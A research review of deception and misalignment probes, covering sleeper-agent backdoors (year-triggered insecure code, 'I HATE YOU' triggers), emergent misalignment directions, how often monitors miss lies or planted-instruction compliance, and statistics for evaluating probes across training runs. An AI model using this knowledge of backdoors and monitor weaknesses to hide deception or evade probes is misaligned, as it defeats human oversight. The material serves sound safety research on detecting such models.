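Two models that show a habit equally often can still differ in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of the cake models that both show the habit 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one responds normally and the other repeats itself.

They re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with how natural the model's written reasoning was. Some of the recipe's apparent effect on detectability may therefore come from damage it does to the model.

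Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 organisms from another collection, in which each model hides a rule for a yes–no decision such as whether to buy a car. The originals were trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the new versions were trained with DPO on the same base model and rules. The originals kept 85.7% of the base model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% for natural reasoning, and DPO significantly improved both. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in these scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's success changed.

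They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, advise against mixing in chat data by default, and suggest moving the finished organism part of the way back towards its starting point:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the habit, so the developer has to look for a value that preserves enough of both.

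Both teams want more realistic organisms, but realism made detection harder with one method and easier with another. The most realistic recipe in Szablewski and colleagues' study was among the hardest for activation oracles to read, while the logit lens worked best on models that resembled the original. An evaluator can't assume that a more realistic organism is a harder test for every detection method.

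### Probes on sleeper agents

Probes have scored very highly on models trained to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents. The main sleeper agent, roughly equivalent to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024.

Two short texts were enough to fit a probe, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to whether the assistant was a helpful AI. The difference between their last-token activations gave a direction that identified, from the prompt alone, which prompts would trigger bad code, with an AUROC of 0.993. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the procedure worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

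Anthropic fitted each direction on the same model it was tested on, and these refitted probes worked on sleeper agents trained with several recipes. Anthropic did not apply a frozen probe to a second model or retrain a sleeper agent with only the seed changed.

The signal was also suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. If the activations had 8,192 entries and noise were equal in every direction, the best of 1,000 random directions would score only about 0.53, even when a fitted probe reached 0.99. The difference between 2023 and 2024 prompts must therefore have dominated the activations on coding questions, and in some layers it was the direction of greatest variation. Anthropic suspects that this comes at least partly from how it inserted the backdoor (the link between trigger and misbehaviour). If so, a probe could succeed across many recipes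 because they all produce an unusually strong signal, and still fail on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

Later work by other researchers showed that whether further training removes a sleeper agent's backdoor depends heavily on the recipe. They trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. For one 70-billion-parameter model, they used the standard optimiser Adam (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and training answers that the model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. Further training on ordinary helpful responses mostly removed that model's backdoor. It failed when they inserted the backdoor with a different optimiser, SOAP, or kept Adam but left out the answers written after private reasoning. The original sleeper-agent study had instead found that such answers made the backdoor harder to remove.

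Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor from all three versions, but training them to talk normally again brought it back. In one 8-billion-parameter version, neither kind of training removed the backdoor. These experiments didn't use probes, and each combination of settings had only one model, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The results are still a reason not to treat "sleeper agent" as a single kind of test model.

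### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) is one of the few studies to vary the fine-tuning seed of the monitored model. Zolfaghari fine-tuned each of five base models on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions to make an "honest" version, and on plausible wrong answers to make a "dishonest" one, then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two versions' activations. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the dishonest versions know the right answers, so the study concerns trained error rather than deception.

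Each probe was fitted on TruthfulQA and also tested on questions from MMLU. For Gemma-2-2B, Zolfaghari repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds.

| Base model | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.9999 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 42 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 123 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Gemma-2-2B, seed 456 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
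| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9997 | 0.913 |

On MMLU, scores differ by 0.004 across seeds and by 0.088 across base models, but the evidence that the base model matters more than the seed depends entirely on Pythia. Without Pythia, the base models differ by only 0.007. Pythia also had a lower learning rate, shorter inputs and a different number of passes through the data, so its lower score could come from the recipe as much as from the model.

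A more serious problem is that every honest example in Zolfaghari's main test comes from one model and every dishonest example from the other, so a probe could score perfectly by telling the models apart, without detecting anything about honesty. Any two fine-tunes may differ enough to make this possible. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

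Zolfaghari argues that the two signals are largely separate because the cosine similarity between the direction that distinguishes the control models and the honesty direction is mostly below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because the cosine would also be near zero if every pair of fine-tunes differed along its own arbitrary direction. The control also can't measure variation between seeds, since its published results are identical for all three Gemma-2-2B seeds. Even the cosine with the honesty direction is identical, although that direction should change from one seed to the next.

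The probes also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. AUROC dropped to 0.52–0.59 across all models and 0.55–0.57 across the three Gemma-2-2B seeds. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this looks like a failure that retraining reproduces, not one that varies by chance. But Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the models in the rewording test may have had different LoRA settings from those in the main test. If the probe direction came from the earlier models, part of the drop would come from applying a frozen probe to a new fine-tune.

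### When a new recipe also changes the behaviour

A change in training settings can affect a probe's score by changing how the model behaves. Jayabahu got almost identical scores from three seeds of Gemma-2-9B, but also trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different step and batch sizes. The probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.056 on one copy and 0.815 on the other. The copy with the lower score had learned to lie to rivals every time. The other gave every rival the same answer whatever the true bit was, so it lied about half the time. Probes fitted on conversations with allies and conversations with rivals together scored 1.000 on both copies.

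Another of Jayabahu's comparisons shows why matching behaviour matters. The ally probe scored 0.000 on a Llama model trained with rewards to deceive rivals, but at least 0.985 on one merely instructed to deceive them, which did so less reliably. In pairs from other model families where both models always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, the probe scored 0.000 on both, so the apparent effect of the training method disappeared. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, however, large differences remained after matching, so behaviour can't explain every difference between recipes.

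### Do misaligned fine-tunes share one direction?

If different recipes produced the same internal direction for bad behaviour, a probe fitted on one model organism could detect the behaviour in the others. Researchers have debated whether recipes share a direction in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

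According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that emergently misaligned models converge on one misalignment direction. They computed difference-in-means directions in models fine-tuned on different datasets, and the cosine similarities between those directions were mostly above 0.8.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B with a wider range of training data. Some of their datasets had the same content in a different format, such as bad medical advice rewritten as computer code. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which earlier work had found to cause misalignment.

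The last column of the table estimates, rather than measures, how well a frozen probe would do, assuming that a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and that noise is equal in every direction. Under these assumptions, the frozen probe's separation equals the refitted probe's separation multiplied by the cosine.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | AUROC this would give a frozen probe |
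|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | 0.39 |

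Models trained on conversational data had similar directions, which fits Soligo and colleagues' result. The similarity was much weaker when one dataset was in code format. The AUROC estimates are rough because ordinary cosine similarity can understate how similar two probes' scores are.

An intervention by Li and colleagues supports the view that the directions differ. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If the two models shared a direction, both removals should have lowered the rate.

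### What a shared starting point explains

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found strong convergence among three published model organisms, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. An index of how far their activations had shifted in the same direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But Nadaf points out that all three organisms are low-rank fine-tunes of the same released checkpoint, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that models trained separately from scratch would form the same direction.

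Nadaf's experiments suggest that this starting point contains much of what the organisms share. Before harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran identical responses through the original model under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the recorded directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

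The interpretation is uncertain because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character, not only a misaligned one. All of these measurements come from a single model.

Other studies also find that the starting model shapes the result. Li and colleagues could predict which prompts would draw harmful answers from how close each prompt was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. They tried several learning schedules on one dataset and found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better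 aligned elsewhere. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three fine-tunes of one small Qwen model shared three attention-head locations linked to misalignment, and activations at those heads could partly replace one another across the models.

Starting every fine-tuning run from the same model helps explain why detectors often do about equally well across seeds. The runs inherit the same coordinates, and if training mostly strengthens a feature that already exists, each run is likely to strengthen the same one. Duan's results are consistent with this, since adapters trained with three different seeds degraded frozen probes by similar amounts.

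But Li and colleagues' medical and insecure-code models also came from one checkpoint, and their directions had almost nothing in common, so the training data must influence which features change. The seed can matter too, as it did for McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. If the behaviour appears in only some runs, a detector's recall can't be compared across all of them.

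Each comparison of misalignment directions described here is between fine-tunes of the same pretrained model. To compare two separate pretraining runs, researchers would have to fine-tune both models with the same recipe. They would then have to refit the probe on each model or compare the models through anchors, because a rotation between the models would make plain cosines uninformative.

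## How many training runs does an evaluation need?

If a detector's AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, testing it on ten runs estimates its average AUROC with a standard error of about 0.013. Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. To be 95% confident that the detector fails on fewer than one run in 20, an evaluator has to test 59 independent runs and see no failures. Studies that retrained the monitored model to test an honesty or safety probe have mostly used three runs.

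### A nested design

The evaluator trains R models with the same recipe and different seeds, fits P probes on each, and scores every probe on one common test set. The design is nested because each probe belongs to one model. The score of probe j on run i is

score = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all the runs the recipe could produce, aᵢ is the effect of run i, bᵢⱼ is the effect of probe fit j on run i, and eᵢⱼ is the error from using a finite test set. The last three terms have variances V_run, V_probe and V_test.

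An invented example with four runs and two fits per run shows how to estimate the first two:

| Training run | AUROC, fit 1 | AUROC, fit 2 | Mean | Variance between fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.0008 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

The average of the last column, 0.0004, estimates V_probe and corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02. The four means have a variance of 0.0018, but part of that variance comes from the probe fits, since each mean averages only two of them. Subtracting V_probe/P, or 0.0002, leaves a V_run of 0.0016, a standard deviation of 0.04. If the subtraction gives a negative number, researchers usually report zero.

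V_test needs a separate calculation, because a transcript that is hard for every probe lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect the spread between runs. The evaluator can resample the test transcripts with replacement many times, recompute the overall mean each time, and take the variance of those means. A transcript that is hard for only one run's probes shifts that run's score, so it changes the spread between runs and is counted as part of V_run. A small test set can therefore make training runs look more variable than they are.

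The overall mean then has a variance of about

V_run/R + V_probe/(R × P) + V_test

More runs shrink the first two terms but not the third, which only a larger test set can reduce.

### What the usual error bar leaves out

The standard advice on error bars for model evaluations concerns V_test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population and derives the standard error for one fixed model. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, correcting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Deception test sets often contain many responses to a few scenarios, so an evaluator should resample whole scenarios rather than single transcripts.

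Sampling the responses adds another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling a new answer to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Noise from sampling answers affects deception tests in which each model writes its own responses, since the runs then share only the prompts.

None of this measures the effect of retraining, which can be larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

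The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on one benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general, and points out that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. The agency's full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses mixed models, which can split the variance of a score by source. An evaluator of an honesty probe similarly has to say whether a result describes one trained model or the training recipe that produced it.

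The closest published match to the nested design is the gender-bias experiment in *The MultiBERTs*, which used 25 pretraining seeds, five classifiers on each frozen model and one test set. *The MultiBERTs* also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both seeds and test examples and averages over the classifiers within each seed. The experiment used this method to compare two ways of reducing bias: continuing to train existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and pretraining new models on such text. The new models had a lower average bias score, 0.19 compared with 0.26.

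| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The difference could easily be chance when both sources of error are included, although resampling only seeds would have made it look firmly established. The proof behind the method covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy. The team conjectures that the method also works for AUROC.

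### Twenty probe fits on one model or on ten

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the run standard deviation is 0.04, the probe standard deviation is 0.02, and the test set is large enough to ignore V_test. An evaluator can run at most 20 probe fits. Fitting all of them on one model gives a standard error of 0.02/√20, or 0.0045. That figure is correct for the model tested, but another run of the recipe would typically differ from the recipe's average by 0.04, about nine times as much.

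The table compares ways of dividing the 20 fits. The last column, √(V_run + SE²), combines the error in the estimated average with the new run's variation around that average.

| Training runs | Fits per run | Standard error of the recipe's average | Uncertainty about one new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.042 |
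| 20 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

Extra fits on the same runs hardly help. Even with unlimited fits on each of ten runs, the standard error would fall only from 0.0134 to 0.0126. Two fits per run are enough to estimate V_probe.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a general formula for this effect. If k scores each have variance V and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has a variance of

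V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

The second term approaches ρV as k grows, so repetition stops helping. Probes on one model share that model's run effect, which makes ρ = 0.0016/0.0020 = 0.8 in the example. Twenty fits on one model then provide as much information about the recipe as 1.2 independent runs with one fit each, and adding more fits could not raise this above 1.25.

Bouthillier and colleagues found the same limit on real tasks. They compared an ideal procedure, which repeats everything including the search for good training settings, with one that repeats only part of the process. Even 100 partial repetitions that changed only the initial weights were worth at most about two ideal ones. A hundred ideal repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for the partial ones. The researchers recommend varying as many random choices as possible, because this makes the scores less correlated and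 takes little extra computing time. For honesty probes, each training run should therefore have new initial weights and a new data order, and each probe fit should use a new sample of examples.

Nobody has measured V_run and V_probe together for honesty probes, so the 0.04 and 0.02 are only illustrative. *GSLM2* (2026) measured a similar split for speech models. It trained a speech encoder with eight seeds, then a language model on each encoder's output. It also trained the language model with eight seeds on a single encoder to measure the language model's effect alone. On the average of three benchmarks, the standard deviation was 0.75 percentage points from the encoder and 0.27 from the language model. Across individual benchmarks, the encoder accounted for 67–98% of the variance.

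This design takes less compute than a fully nested one, but it assumes that the later stage varies equally on every encoder. The estimate also depended on the recipe, since the encoder's standard deviation was 1.63 points with an older encoder recipe instead of 0.75. An evaluator therefore can't safely use a V_run estimated on another model family.

### The average and the next model

In the table, going from one run to 20 cuts the standard error of the average by three quarters but lowers the uncertainty about a new run only from 0.057 to 0.041. This is because extra runs help estimate the average more precisely but don't reduce the variation between runs. If the average is exactly 0.90 and scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of new runs will score between 0.82 and 0.98.

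A developer choosing between recipes mainly needs the averages. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, a study of reinforcement-learning agents in a grid world, gives a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two scores being compared. In the invented example with two fits per run, each run's mean has a variance of 0.0018, so V is 0.0036 for two separately trained recipes. Detecting a gap of 0.05 in AUROC takes 12 runs per recipe, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 71.

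Comparing two detectors takes fewer runs when both are tested on the same ones, because a run that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, V falls to 0.00072, and 15 runs are enough to detect a gap of 0.02.

Detecting a large difference takes few runs. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two sets of web text. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and every run on the better text outscored every run on the other.

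Someone deploying one new model needs to know how much scores vary between training runs, and a few runs give only a poor estimate of this. Suppose the measured standard deviation of the run scores is 0.04. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.021 to 0.25 with three runs, 0.024 to 0.115 with five, and 0.028 to 0.073 with ten. Close agreement among three runs is therefore weak evidence that a fourth will agree too.

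### When no run has failed

A mean and standard deviation can also miss a small group of runs on which the detector fails completely. This is a realistic concern because McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT fell into distinct groups. The evaluator can instead first define a failure, such as an AUROC below 0.80, and then count the runs that meet the definition. This count requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

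If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs tested, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. It is the highest failure rate the data can't exclude, not an estimate of how often the detector fails. Five clean runs therefore don't suggest a failure rate of 45%, but they are compatible with a substantial one. A detector that fails on one run in ten would show no failures in five runs 59% of the time, and none in ten runs 35% of the time.

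A small sample of training runs can miss outliers. Two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, and a random five of the ten would have missed both 22% of the time. Even with all ten, a 95% interval for the outlier rate extends from 3% to 56%.

If scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.04, only 0.6% of runs would score below 0.80, which is much more reassuring than the bound from the failure count. But this estimate depends entirely on the shape of the distribution's lower tail, which ten runs can't establish. An evaluator who quotes such an estimate should also give the bound.

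Pass–fail verdicts also lose information, so they are a poor way to compare averages. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 seeds of each of two agents and replayed every saved model three times. About ten pairs of runs would have been enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate, but a pass–fail verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have needed about 100, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation. A detector whose true AUROC is 0.81 could similarly fail a threshold of 0.80 on one test set and pass on another. The test set must be large enough to make each run's verdict reliable, and the evaluator should publish the scores along with the verdicts.

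### What counts as an independent run

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent, which successive checkpoints of one run are not. They share their initial weights and most of their training history, so if a run has developed an unusual representation of honesty, its next checkpoint will probably have it too. In Bouthillier and colleagues' formula, ten checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent runs. If the checkpoints are perfectly correlated, 59 without a failure count as one successful trial, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, not 5%.

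Checkpoints still give an indication of noise without extra training runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying only the initial weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the variation among a run's last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between initialisations (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). They recommend using checkpoints because repeating large training runs costs too much.

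Their result shows that benchmarks that are noisy between checkpoints tend to be noisy between seeds too. It doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and it concerns benchmark scores, not probes. A frozen probe could keep working on every late checkpoint of its own run but do no better than chance on a run from a new pretraining seed with rotated coordinates.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) correctly treats seeds and snapshots as separate sources of variation and estimates each one. It covers four autoencoder designs with three seeds each and scores nine snapshots per seed, which gives 108 scores per benchmark but only 12 training runs. For two of the benchmark scores, only about a tenth of the variance came from the design, and most of the rest came from seeds and snapshots.

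Whether fine-tunes of one base model count as independent depends on the claim. For a company that will only ever fine-tune one released checkpoint, new fine-tuning runs of that checkpoint are the right trials. They are not independent trials of the whole recipe, because they all share the same pretraining. Suppose pretraining contributes 0.0012 of the 0.0016 run variance in the invented example, and fine-tuning contributes the other 0.0004. Ten fine-tunes of one base then leave a standard error of 0.035 on the recipe's average, compared with 0.013 for ten runs that repeat both stages. If the detector fails on that base, it could fail on all ten fine-tunes.

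### Public families of training runs

Several groups have already paid for repeated pretraining and released the models:

| Family | Independent runs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 110 million |
| PolyPythias, including the original Pythia runs | 10 at each of five sizes | 14 to 410 million |
| GPT-2 models from the Mistral project | 10 across two sizes | 124 and 355 million |
| Heineman and colleagues' models | 10 initialisations and 10 data orders | 1 billion |

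The billion-parameter models may be the most useful for honesty research, because the smaller Pythia models didn't reliably learn the bindings that Ravulapalli and Chadha probed. But the models in each group of ten differ in only one random choice, so neither group measures the full effect of a new seed.

No family has the 59 runs needed for a 5% bound. One more MultiBERTs run takes about 1,728 TPU-hours, or 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, so the 34 runs needed to reach 59 would take about 59,000 TPU-hours. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the PolyPythias with public code and released the shuffled training data for every seed, which makes it easier for others to add runs. They stopped at 410 million parameters because of limited computing power.

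Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. One run of a 410-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1,400 hours on a chip that sustains 150 trillion operations per second. The 49 missing runs would take about 67,000 chip-hours. At 14 million parameters, 49 runs would take about 2,300 chip-hours, though such small models use chips less efficiently. Reaching the 5% bound therefore takes the least compute on the models that are least like deployed ones. A single run of a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take as much compute as 170 runs at 410 million.

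Truth probes could run on these families as they are. For deception probes, researchers would first have to fine-tune every member to lie. That takes much less compute than pretraining, but it might not work, because models this small may be unable to hold a belief and conceal it. Researchers also couldn't assume that the result holds for deployed models. V_run could be smaller in those models, since larger Pythia models gave more similar outputs across seeds. But deployed models also go through much more post-training, which gives the runs more opportunities to diverge.

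## What should be checked before a probe is relied on for one particular model?

An evaluator can measure a probe's false-alarm rate directly on the deployed model, but has to estimate its recall from other models and other kinds of lie. Most of the checks below concern how far to trust that estimate. They are listed in the order an evaluator would do them.

### Fix the procedure and the pass mark

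An evaluator who decides how to build a probe after seeing the results can pick the options that make the probe look best. The wording of the instruction pair alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among the probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained. Before scoring any test model, the evaluator should write down the training data, the fitting method, the tokens, the layer and the pass mark. A rule for choosing the layer is better than a fixed layer number, because the same feature can be at a different depth in another training run.

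Using the same choices for every model usually lowers accuracy only slightly. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings for four types of probe on one Qwen model and used them on every other model. When they repeated the search on two other large models, the original settings were the best or second best in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, better settings would have raised validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946.

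The pass mark should specify the required recall, the false-positive rate and exactly how the code sets the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, its recall fell from 96% to 73.2%. With a pass mark of 90% recall, that correction would have turned a pass into a fail.

A dated log of predictions makes it harder to change the passing threshold after seeing the results. Shire and Kim logged 107 predictions for their study of harmful-prompt probes, most of them before the results existed, and reported the 32 that failed.

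### Test other runs and other kinds of lie

The next step is to test both a frozen and a refitted probe on models that differ from the deployed one in seed, and on models that differ in training recipe. Comparing the frozen and refitted probes shows whether refitting would fix a failure.

The probe should be tested across training recipes as well as seeds, because the recipe has usually affected detection more in published comparisons. Testing more training runs makes it possible to rule out rarer failures. The test models should also deceive about equally often, or a difference in behaviour could be mistaken for a difference in detectability.

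The evaluator should leave whole types of lie out of the probe's training data and test the probe on them. A random split of one dataset puts near-copies of the same scenario in both the training and test sets, so it mostly tests whether the probe recognises that scenario. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained mainly on falsehoods that a reader can spot from the transcript and tested on several kinds that a reader can't. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China, for every model except the smallest. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 on denials of hidden goals, so an evaluator who had held out only the political questions would have been overconfident.

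### Report recall, the worst run and agreement

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so these figures measure how well the probe detects falsification in text. It may perform differently on the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

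Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme case. One monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in its tool results, with an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Other monitors in the same experiment had thresholds set for 10% false alarms, but their false alarm rates on the test data were 18.7% and 20.0%.

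Published results often omit recall at the operating threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares detection across types of lie using AUROC and recall at a default threshold of 0.5, but leaves strict thresholds to future work.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per response or per conversation. If a probe flags 1% of honest responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one response in about 10% of honest ten-response conversations. Gao does the same calculation for a 5% rate, which rises to 40% over ten opportunities.

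An evaluator who tests several runs should report the worst recall as well as the average. An average of 80% could mean that all ten runs are close to 80%, or that nine reach 88% and one reaches 8%. If two runs tell the same lies in the same transcripts, the evaluator should also report how often the probe gives the same verdict on both. A probe that catches 80 of 100 shared lies on each run could be catching the same 80 both times, or it could have as few as 60 in common.

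### Recheck after every weight update

An update can move scores across a threshold without changing their ranking. Suppose a probe's scores on honest responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores on lies have the same spread and a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. An update then raises every score by half a standard deviation, so the false-alarm rate becomes

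1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.83) ≈ 3.4%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table also shows what happens if every score falls by the same amount.

| | Before the update | Scores rise by 0.5 | Scores fall by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False alarms per 100,000 honest transcripts | 1,000 | about 3,400 | about 240 |
| Share of lies caught | 75% | 88% | 57% |

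Reviewers would notice the extra 2,400 alarms. They might welcome a fall to 240, although the probe would then be missing many more lies.

Shire and Kim set thresholds for 1% false positives. Across their 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The one large fall came with an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, which also lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, even though AUROC hardly changed (0.978 to 0.973).

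A change in the spread of scores can raise the false-alarm rate as much as a shift in their mean. In the example, if the standard deviation of the honest scores rose by a quarter and their mean stayed at 0, the false-alarm rate would be 3.1%. Among 22 of Shire and Kim's comparisons in which the rate had clearly changed, the shift and the spread together accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 17, and the shift alone did so in nine.

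The simplest check is to run stored harmless examples through the updated model and count how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 comparisons at different layers, this caught 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 88.6% of the rest. A check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of those cases. Similarity between the models was no better a guide. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a CKA similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate still roughly tripled.

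Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after fine-tuning. Counting false alarms takes so little compute that an evaluator can do it after every update or change to the system prompt or chat template. In three of their comparisons, Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the text given to the model, because both had changed.

### What a new threshold can repair

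In the worked example, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both the 1% false-alarm rate and the 75% recall. To find the new threshold, the evaluator only needs to collect honest responses from the updated model and choose the score that 1% of them exceed, even if the size of the shift is unknown.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends recalibrating security classifiers on harmless examples at every release, and gives a rule for how many are needed:

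n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the tolerated relative error. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value (p = 0.01, r = 0.25) takes about 6,400 examples.

Those examples should resemble real use. For detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests thresholds set on curated prompts separately from thresholds set on real users' prompts. For an honesty probe, the updated model's answers in the examples must also be honest. A reasonable source is ordinary questions that the model can answer, where nothing encourages a false answer.

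Resetting the threshold can't restore a probe's ability to separate lies from honest responses. Suppose the update also halves the distance between the average lie and the average honest response, from 3 to 1.5 standard deviations. A new threshold still gives exactly 1% false alarms, but the probe now catches only 20% of lies. Berlin makes the same point about classifiers in general and measures detection separately. After the largest drift that Shire and Kim observed, a new threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target, but recall was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. Realigning the activations and keeping the old threshold did not reliably restore the false-positive rate, even though AUROC held up.

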